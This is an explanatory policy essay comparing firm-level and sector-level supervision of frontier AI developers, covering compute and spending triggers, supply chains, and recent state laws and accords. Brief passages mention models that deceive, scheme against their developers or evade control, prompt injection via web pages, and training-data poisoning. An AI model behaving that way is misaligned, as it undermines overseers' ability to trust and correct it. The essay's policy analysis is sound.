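# Supervising AI risk at the level of whole sectors versus individual developers

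## What it means to supervise a firm or a sector

Supervision is ongoing oversight of companies by officials who can demand information, use their own judgement and require changes. Bank supervision is the best-known example, and regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicines work in similar ways. Governments are now considering it for artificial intelligence (AI), where most rules so far place duties on a particular company or model.

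Firm-level supervision, which many writers call entity-based, assesses and directs one company at a time. Sector-level supervision, also called ecosystem-based or system-wide, assesses risk across a whole group of firms and the links between them. The case for adding sector-level supervision rests on a suspicion that some AI risks arise between firms, and that an official who examines each firm separately would miss them. Testing that suspicion requires some idea of what supervisors do and who the firms are.

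### Supervision, rules, licences and liability

The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, a page the US central bank wrote for the general public, distinguishes supervision from regulation. Regulation sets the rules that banks must follow. Supervision is the work of examiners, who study a bank's operations, its main risks and how well it manages them. They can require the bank to correct problems they find, but they do not run it. The Federal Reserve says it has examiners as well as rules because "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk".

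Capital requirements combine rules with judgement. A rule sets how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold. But the amount a given bank needs depends on how good its loans are and how competent its managers are, and no rule can settle that from a distance. Macey points out in *It’s Not Regulation, It’s Supervision!* that supervisors make those assessments, and that in unstable times they sometimes tighten or relax the requirement.

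In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes the same arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supervisors would read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level. They would have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or revoking a licence. Each power is weak without the other, because supervisors need information to choose a response and discretion to act on what they learn.

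When supervisors have discretion, companies cannot always tell in advance how to comply, and officials may act arbitrarily or grow too fond of the industry they oversee. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the danger of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. The same test is sensible for a sector-level supervisor, who would have to do something that firm-level supervisors cannot.

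A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show where a government could require one. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith would also attach lasting conditions, such as monitoring a model once it is in use. Supervision means checking that the company meets those conditions. Wills makes supervision itself a condition of permission, with a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

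A developer could also agree to oversight by contract, without any statute. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends starting with contracts but acknowledges that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It argues that durable oversight of the most powerful systems needs a law with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

Liability applies after someone is harmed and sues, when a court decides whether the company must pay. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The prospect of paying for such damage gives developers a reason to take care, even if no official foresees the worm. But liability has serious limits. The victim must show that the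 developer's conduct caused the injury, which is hard when several companies contributed to the system. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters. A final judgment can take years or even decades. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability usefully complements regulation but is a poor substitute for it.

The supervision of large American banks is the model for intensive firm-level supervision. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. The banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the teams spend most of their time reading them. They start with the bank's own process for managing risk and examine the underlying data when an answer seems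 inadequate. Such a team can know one bank very well, but that does not mean anyone knows how all eight would act in the same crisis.

### The companies between a model and its user

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' records. A frontier developer trained the model inside it, probably in data centres owned by a cloud provider, which rents out computing power. A model host runs the finished model on its servers and answers requests. An integrator, perhaps a medical-software firm, connects the model to the records system, adds its own instructions and filters, and sells the result. The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use, usually one that runs on another company's model. The doctor who reads the summary is the user, and the patient bears the consequences without taking part in any of these steps.

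Sources define "deployer" and "provider" differently. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Under this definition, the hospital is a deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the integrator, the firm in the middle, and call the hospital the user. The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. In the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, a provider is the cloud company that hosts the model.

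One company often has several roles in the AI supply chain. The OECD lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as firms that both develop and host models, Meta as one that only develops them, and Deep Infra among those that only host other companies' models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the whole network from public documents. They began with 36 large model companies, ran monthly web searches from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract every relationship the documents described. After they removed duplicates and organisations that barely appeared, 4,520 organisations remained, with about 37,000 recorded ties. Coverage is densest around the large developers, so the map probably has the most gaps among hospitals and other deployers.

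A developer's control over a model depends on how deployers access it. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many developers keep the weights private, and customers send requests over the internet to servers that the developer or an approved host controls. The developer can then log what people ask, refuse some requests, correct a fault for everyone at once, or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The hospital could run such a model on its own machines and keep patients' data in the building, but the developer could not see how the model was used or recall it.

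*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading private ones. It credits open weights with spreading power and reducing single points of failure, but warns that anyone can trivially disable safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters. For a supervisor, this means that the same release that weakens a developer's control over a model can also let a hospital use it without depending on the developer's servers.

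### Two meanings of "sector"

"Sector" can mean the AI industry itself (developers, cloud providers, hosts and integrators) or a part of the economy that uses AI, such as health care or banking. A sector-level supervisor of the AI industry would ask how developers depend on the same data centres, or how one company's release of model weights affects the other companies' precautions. A health care supervisor would ask how many hospitals rely on the same model. These supervisors would most likely be different bodies with different powers. A health regulator can give orders to hospitals but may have no authority over a developer in another country.

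Problems in the AI industry can spread to a sector that uses AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe one way this can happen. The upfront cost of training models is so high that a few large vendors tend to dominate, and banks that buy their analysis from the same vendors may come to hold the same beliefs and buy or sell assets together. Financial authorities already have tools for looking across firms, including macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, and official money-laundering risk ratings for entire lines of business.

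### Ten hospitals

A supervisor can't get a view of the whole sector by assessing every firm well and adding up the results. A small calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI system with a 1% chance of failing in any year, though real failures are rarely so clear-cut.

If the failures are independent, one hospital's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The chance that five particular hospitals fail while the other five do not is then 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. There are 252 ways to choose five hospitals out of ten, so the chance of exactly five failures is about 2.40 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the chances of six through ten failures raises this only slightly, so the chance of at least five failures is about 2.42 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 41 million.

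If all ten hospitals instead use the same model, and any failure of it affects them all, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is the chance that the model fails, 1 in 100. That is roughly 400,000 times as high as it would be if each hospital used a separate model and the models failed independently.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own yearly risk | 1% | 1% |
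| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 100 |

Each hospital correctly assesses its own risk at 1% in both cases, so better assessments of the same kind would not help. The average number of failures is also the same, and the shared model looks safer by one measure, because a year without any failure is more likely. The two cases differ in whether neighbouring hospitals can take in patients when a system goes down. They probably can if one hospital's system fails, but not if all ten fail at once.

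Any real group of hospitals would fall between these two extremes, but even a small shared risk greatly raises the chance of many failures. If only a tenth of each hospital's 1% risk of failure came from a common model and the rest from local causes, the chance of five or more failures would still be about 1 in 1,000.

To find out which hospitals use the same model, somebody has to ask all ten and compare the answers. This may be difficult, because the hospitals could buy from ten software firms that all rent one model, and each hospital might know only the name of its own supplier. Cen and colleagues record one such indirect link, in which the Chinese technology company ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Their map relies on public documents, so it misses private deals that an official with the power to demand contracts could see.

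This does not prove that the official must work in a sector-level body. A health regulator that inspects hospitals one by one could add a question about suppliers to its form. The supervisor of the shared model's developer could press for a lower failure rate, which would help all ten hospitals. That supervisor would still need to learn that ten hospitals depended on the model, and Reed and colleagues observe that developers generally do not know how others will use their models.

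### Where risk may escape a firm's supervisor

Risk may slip past a supervisor of single firms in three ways:

- Release of weights: once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and alter copies that no order to the developer will reach.
- Shared dependencies: when many organisations rely on the same model, cloud provider, software component or data source, one fault can strike them all although each looks sound on its own.
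- Deployer chains: when a developer, one or more integrators and a deployer each add something to a system, harm can come from the combination, which none of them sees whole.

People who take all three seriously still disagree about the remedy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier AI law to cover large developers, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research, and to address the risks of everything those companies do. They leave some room for rules on models and uses, but treat these as secondary. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, attributes much of the danger to the institutions that use AI, where a technically sound model can do harm because the incentives are bad or nobody can contest a decision. One of Terren's examples is a hiring tool that learned from past hiring decisions to mark down candidates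 who had attended women's colleges.

A developer's supervisor has little power over an employer's hiring practices. But a labour regulator could supervise that employer as a single firm, and Terren, who calls for "safe ecosystems", does not name an authority to oversee them. The disagreement is over whether released weights, shared dependencies and chains of deployers need a supervisor responsible for a whole sector, or whether firms would only need to be supervised better. In the second case, officials would ask each company about its suppliers and customers and share what they learn.

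## The case for supervising individual developers

Only a few companies build frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to cover large developers as whole companies, counted five to ten in the United States in July 2025. They think the main task of such a law, for now, is to gather information. Nobody knows how large the risks are or how best to measure them, and most of the evidence is inside the companies.

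A law of this kind needs a trigger, which determines the companies or models it covers, and duties for whoever is covered. Most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is about the trigger. They reject rules on particular uses, such as those in Texas bill HB 1709, as the main tool for frontier risks, because a tendency to deceive people would arise during training and a customer could hardly detect it. They also reject rules on models, which usually apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation in training.

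### Why training compute is a poor trigger

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. No research had found that models become dangerous at that point. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often has to use a rough proxy, but they object that training compute was ceasing to be a good one.

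When lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on training compute, experts assumed that about 99% of that compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had further trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to reason at length before replying. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and it did better the longer it ran on a question. The thresholds don't count that extra computation because it happens when someone uses the model, not during training.

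*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, illustrates the size of the effect with two OpenAI models. On a test of very hard science questions, the earlier GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 on its high setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on top of GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining, the scores would barely have moved. A threshold based on total training operations counts both kinds of training equally.

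The computation a model uses at run time matters in later models too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute records the least text that any AI agent had to process to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Agents had to process more text for tasks that take people longer. A model that fails a hacking test may therefore pass it when allowed to process more text, with no change in its training.

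Small models are another problem for the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and that the mini models probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers can make a small model this capable through distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the small model and ignore the compute used to train the larger one. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than running a single large one.

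A compute threshold also requires a decision about which compute to count. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to produce this text, while President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, that compute came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, and some experimental techniques add nothing, so someone must decide whether the wasted work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor should be covered because of where its design came from.

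They think each of these questions has several defensible answers. Different states may choose different ones, a company near the threshold will prefer whichever keeps it below, and regulators may end up checking arithmetic without making anyone safer. California has since settled one of the questions by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its threshold, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This makes the total more complete, but an operation used for reasoning training still counts the same as one used for pretraining, although it may add far more capability.

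A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper, and it can include a large, outdated model while leaving out a small, capable new one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

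Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law that named the dangerous property itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive, would reward ignorance. It would cover a developer that tested for deception and found it, but not one that never tested.

Compute thresholds can reasonably be defended as a first filter, which is the only use *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends for them. Under its proposal, models above the threshold would undergo tests and risk assessments, and the results would help determine what precautions they need. Epoch AI adds that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, that officials can audit the figure afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies. Missing a dangerous model at this stage is worse than catching a harmless one, because later tests can clear the harmless model but nobody will test the dangerous one.

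### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the Claude developer Anthropic, gave new evidence of what the filter misses. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and that many of the models used "considerably less". Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

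In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could only infer that some capable models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A leading developer has since confirmed that most of its releases over a year did, so a law that applied this threshold to each model separately would not have covered them.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. If even one did, a law that covers every developer with at least one model above the threshold would still cover Anthropic. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid of this sort, in which a single model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million of compute, brings the whole company under supervision. They consider it a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence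 against using compute to choose which models to examine, but much weaker evidence against using it to choose which companies to supervise.

Nesov guesses that if one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. These numbers are speculative, but if efficiency keeps improving, a fixed amount of compute or money will train a more capable model each year. A trigger based on either would therefore become outdated, though a spending trigger would probably do so more slowly because a company's research budget also pays for salaries, experiments and failed runs.

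Another property of the model might work better than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage gives the loss figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a capability index in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

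| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 is well ahead of it. Anthropic has an interest in how AI development is limited, but these figures agree with Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1. Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic instead wants several measures, including how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which describes a company rather than a model.

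### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was meant to prevent such failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law that covers only how developers handle models would address none of these problems.

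Other dangers arise when models work together inside one company. In one example, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be tolerable alone, but if the agent can consult the weaker model, the two together may pose a serious biological risk that would not show up in either model's assessment. Or a company might use a powerful model to trade on the financial markets, where the danger would also depend on the company's trading strategy, staff and other software. A model with a hidden fault might also help to train its successors or monitor the company's security, and so spread the fault to systems that would have passed any test of their own.

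Such risks are hard to judge from public information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that account relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and the company's monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. Anthropic then gave METR extensive access for a new assessment. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

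METR's work shows that outsiders can do this kind of assessment at one company when the company gives them access. A government supervisor would not need the company's consent, and an official who found a serious problem could order a change. The supervisor might keep the same material confidential, though, so readers would not necessarily learn more.

Anthropic has also started to publish figures about itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. A regulator who examined models one at a time would have no obvious reason to ask for these figures.

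Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by comparing drugs with banks. American law regulates drugs mainly product by product. Drug development is slow, the process changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Much of financial regulation therefore depends on a firm's type and size.

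Supporters of supervising individual developers think a widely used AI system is more like a bank than a drug. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on it while attackers look for ways around its safeguards, plant instructions on web pages for it to read, or slip malicious material into its training data. An attack could disrupt businesses across the economy even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. The developer has to keep watching and correcting the system, so its safety depends on how well the company does this. The comparison with a bank works best for models that the developer runs on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is more like a drug that has left the factory, except that anyone can alter the model.

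### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. They present this as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a condition about models.

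The $1 billion and 10²⁶-operation thresholds are both proxies, and neither figure is special. The case for the spending trigger is that it should need less frequent revision, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and that a legislator with no training in AI can understand it. A high figure also spares start-ups and directs a government with few technical staff to the companies that matter most. A low figure would lose some of that advantage. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, sets no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model.

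A spending trigger has its own problems of definition. Accountants would have to separate covered research from a company's other activities, which are extensive at a large technology firm. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that developers publicly account for all their compute, devotes a whole supplement to distinguishing research that increases capabilities from other research. For a trigger, though, the distinction matters only near the $1 billion threshold. If experts disagree by 10% about what counts, the dispute affects companies that spend between about $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion a year, while a company that spends $5 billion is covered either way.

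The law would also no longer need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A duty to report every change would be unworkable, but any list of changes important enough to report might omit the dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have each covered company report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any system it is training, storing or running. The company would also explain how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, regardless of what it called the result.

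### From disclosure to nuclear-style inspection

The paper leaves open what else a covered company should have to do, partly because its two authors may disagree. The lightest rules would require a company to disclose, to the public or the government, how it trains and tests its models, guards against insider threats and monitors important internal uses. A stricter law might require a written plan for managing new risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest rules would resemble those for nuclear safety, with a licence for each site, constant inspection, security clearances and compulsory training for operators.

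California's government has moved towards strict supervision. In November 2026 the Governor announced recommendations for safety standards written by the state, independent checks throughout training and use, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The standards would apply to all AI companies, so a state can want intensive oversight without limiting it to the largest developers.

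Wills would let supervisors adjust developers' obligations as they learn more. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be obsolete, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A legislature that must set every rule in advance can either impose strict duties on thin evidence or wait for clear evidence, which may come too late. Supervisors could begin by observing how developers use their own models internally and learning about new capabilities before the public does. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or arrange for institutions whose safety depends on preparing to do so before a powerful system becomes widely available.

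This argument does not depend on a spending trigger, and Wills's own example uses training compute. But a law that let his supervisors examine only models above a threshold would be of little use to them, because the internal uses that worry him may involve any of a company's systems.

### Officials who stay with one company

Dedicated teams that follow one company all year, like the Federal Reserve's, are expensive, and only finance and nuclear power have them. Their supporters think frontier AI shares the features that justify the expense in those industries.

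A company that knows which figures an official will ask for can improve those figures and neglect the rest, but it would struggle more to prepare for an official who may ask about anything. Large developers are also complicated organisations whose own engineers only partly understand the technology, so an outsider needs months or years to learn how one of them works. A yearly inspection, or one tied to a model's release, could also come too late. Developers now concentrate their safety tests around release, but the most serious problems may start earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research.

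Most of the work would be routine, with frequent reports, automatic monitoring of a few important figures, and regular meetings with everyone from board members to engineers. Occasionally the officials would study one subject in depth, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising result from the company's safety tests. They might read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or test a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They would do their closest study of a model's weights at the company's offices, so that the government did not hold a second copy that could be stolen.

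Even this team would depend on the company for information, because 20 people could not read all the material and would mostly see what employees had selected and summarised. Banks forbid staff to discuss business on private email so that supervisors can check their messages, but staff can still avoid leaving a record by talking in person. Supporters reply that every other kind of regulator knows even less, and that a company caught hiding something can expect a much more thorough examination.

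The reply does not work for regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee at the public's expense. Supporters of dedicated teams accept that supervision makes this danger worse. Supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in confidence, which makes favouritism hard for others to notice. Some will hope for a job at the company, where the pay is far higher. Others may spend so long among its staff that they begin to share their outlook.

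Regulators can rotate supervisors to a different company at least every five years, or make them wait several years before they take a job in the industry. They can have a second agency review the work, or appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Some of these remedies have drawbacks, because an official who moves on takes away the detailed knowledge that was the reason for having a dedicated team.

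Another remedy is the horizontal examination, in which supervisors study one question at several companies at once. This makes it harder for a single company to win the officials over, and it lets them see things that a team dedicated to one company would not. Bank supervisors used these examinations more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics blamed them for watching each bank closely but neglecting the connections between banks. Supporters of dedicated AI supervision know this history, but they consider the comparable risk in AI, that agents from different companies might interact harmfully, too speculative to plan for yet.

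Staffing limits this approach. The Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 supervisors to each large bank. At that ratio, ten AI developers would need 150 to 200 supervisors, which is feasible, although a government would struggle to match the industry's salaries. Two hundred developers would need 3,000 to 4,000, and there may not be that many qualified people willing to do the job.

### Splitting a company to stay below the line

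Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just beneath it. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on frontier AI rules in 2023, compare compute thresholds with the American requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000. Many people responded by breaking large payments into smaller ones. Similarly, an AI developer that spends $1.6 billion a year on research could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing the work among four subsidiaries that spend $400 million each.

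Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before. Banking regulators check whether separate companies are under common control, and in labour law the question is whether they really operate as one enterprise. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and bankruptcy judges can merge the accounts of related firms. Under a common-control test, the four subsidiaries would count as one developer with a budget of $1.6 billion. California already counts revenue in a similar way. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates" had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

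With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one of them would also be easy to notice. This is a good answer to sham divisions, but a less complete one where independent companies share the work, because there would be no deception to expose. For instance, one company could generate training data, another train the model and a third adapt it, each below the threshold and none controlled by the others.

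### Dangerous systems behind the frontier

The other objection is harder to answer. Dangerous capabilities could spread until even a model well behind the best could help many people make a biological weapon. A trigger set at $1 billion would then leave out most of the organisations that could build or run such a model. This scenario is plausible because training has already become much cheaper and small models have quickly caught up with large ones. Both trends count against compute thresholds and make it easier for a modest-sized company to build something dangerous.

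Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, but argue that it would still be necessary because the leading developers would pose risks that others did not. Some of these risks might be new, such as models that scheme against their developers during training. Others would be more severe versions of familiar risks, because the most capable agents could give a criminal more help. Governments would also still need to learn what was coming next, and the frontier would be the best place to learn it.

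The authors admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the systems behind it. If a manageable number of firms were building models with a particular danger, a second law could cover those firms, but the authors doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might achieve little unless governments cooperated closely across borders. The authors endorse only one measure without much hesitation, which is a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

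Supervising a few large developers works as long as the companies with the largest budgets pose the greatest dangers. The case for sector-level supervision begins when they no longer do. A government can then lower the threshold for supervision until it covers more firms than its officials could ever know well, or it can leave the smaller firms unsupervised. Either way, somebody would have to find out which capabilities had spread, how many organisations had them and where the next harm was likely to occur. The team assigned to one developer could answer these questions only for that developer, however good its access.

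A sector-level authority would not necessarily do better. Like a firm-level supervisor, it could not inspect thousands of small developers, and it would have little control over an anonymous person with a downloaded model. But it might see where the danger is growing and who is exposed to it. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan's preferred remedy requires that knowledge, because a government that wants to protect power grids, hospitals and banks has to decide which to protect first.

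## What AI laws and agreements now supervise

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models, and six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. These all treat developers individually. But an official who received reports from every developer could begin to judge the AI industry as a whole, so it matters who gets the information and what they must do with it.

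### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, have extra duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the office within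 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A company comes under California's act if it trains even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the duties apply only to models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer and still not have to produce a release report for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

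The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If one model wrote faulty summaries of patients' records in ten hospitals and 60 patients were seriously harmed, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the harm, because the model would have done none of those things.

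New York uses the same thresholds and definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers send reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. They have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office will be able to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

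In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits start in 2028 under the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive a redacted report, so the auditor will usually know more about the company than they do.

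The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework. This check does not establish whether the framework is good, and in all three states the developer decides most of its contents. These laws are therefore closer to compulsory disclosure than to the supervision that bank examiners practise.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about critical safety incidents across companies. New York's new office must do the same from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. The New York and Illinois reports must also include anything else that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. Officials could use that clause to assess the whole AI industry, but a short summary of the past year's incidents would also comply.

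The incident reports would provide little information for such an assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison which found that SB 53 imposes no duty to report near misses. The law also has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. Ten minor failures with a common cause could therefore be missing from California's annual figures.

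### The White House Accord

The main federal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. The accord is "morally binding", meaning voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

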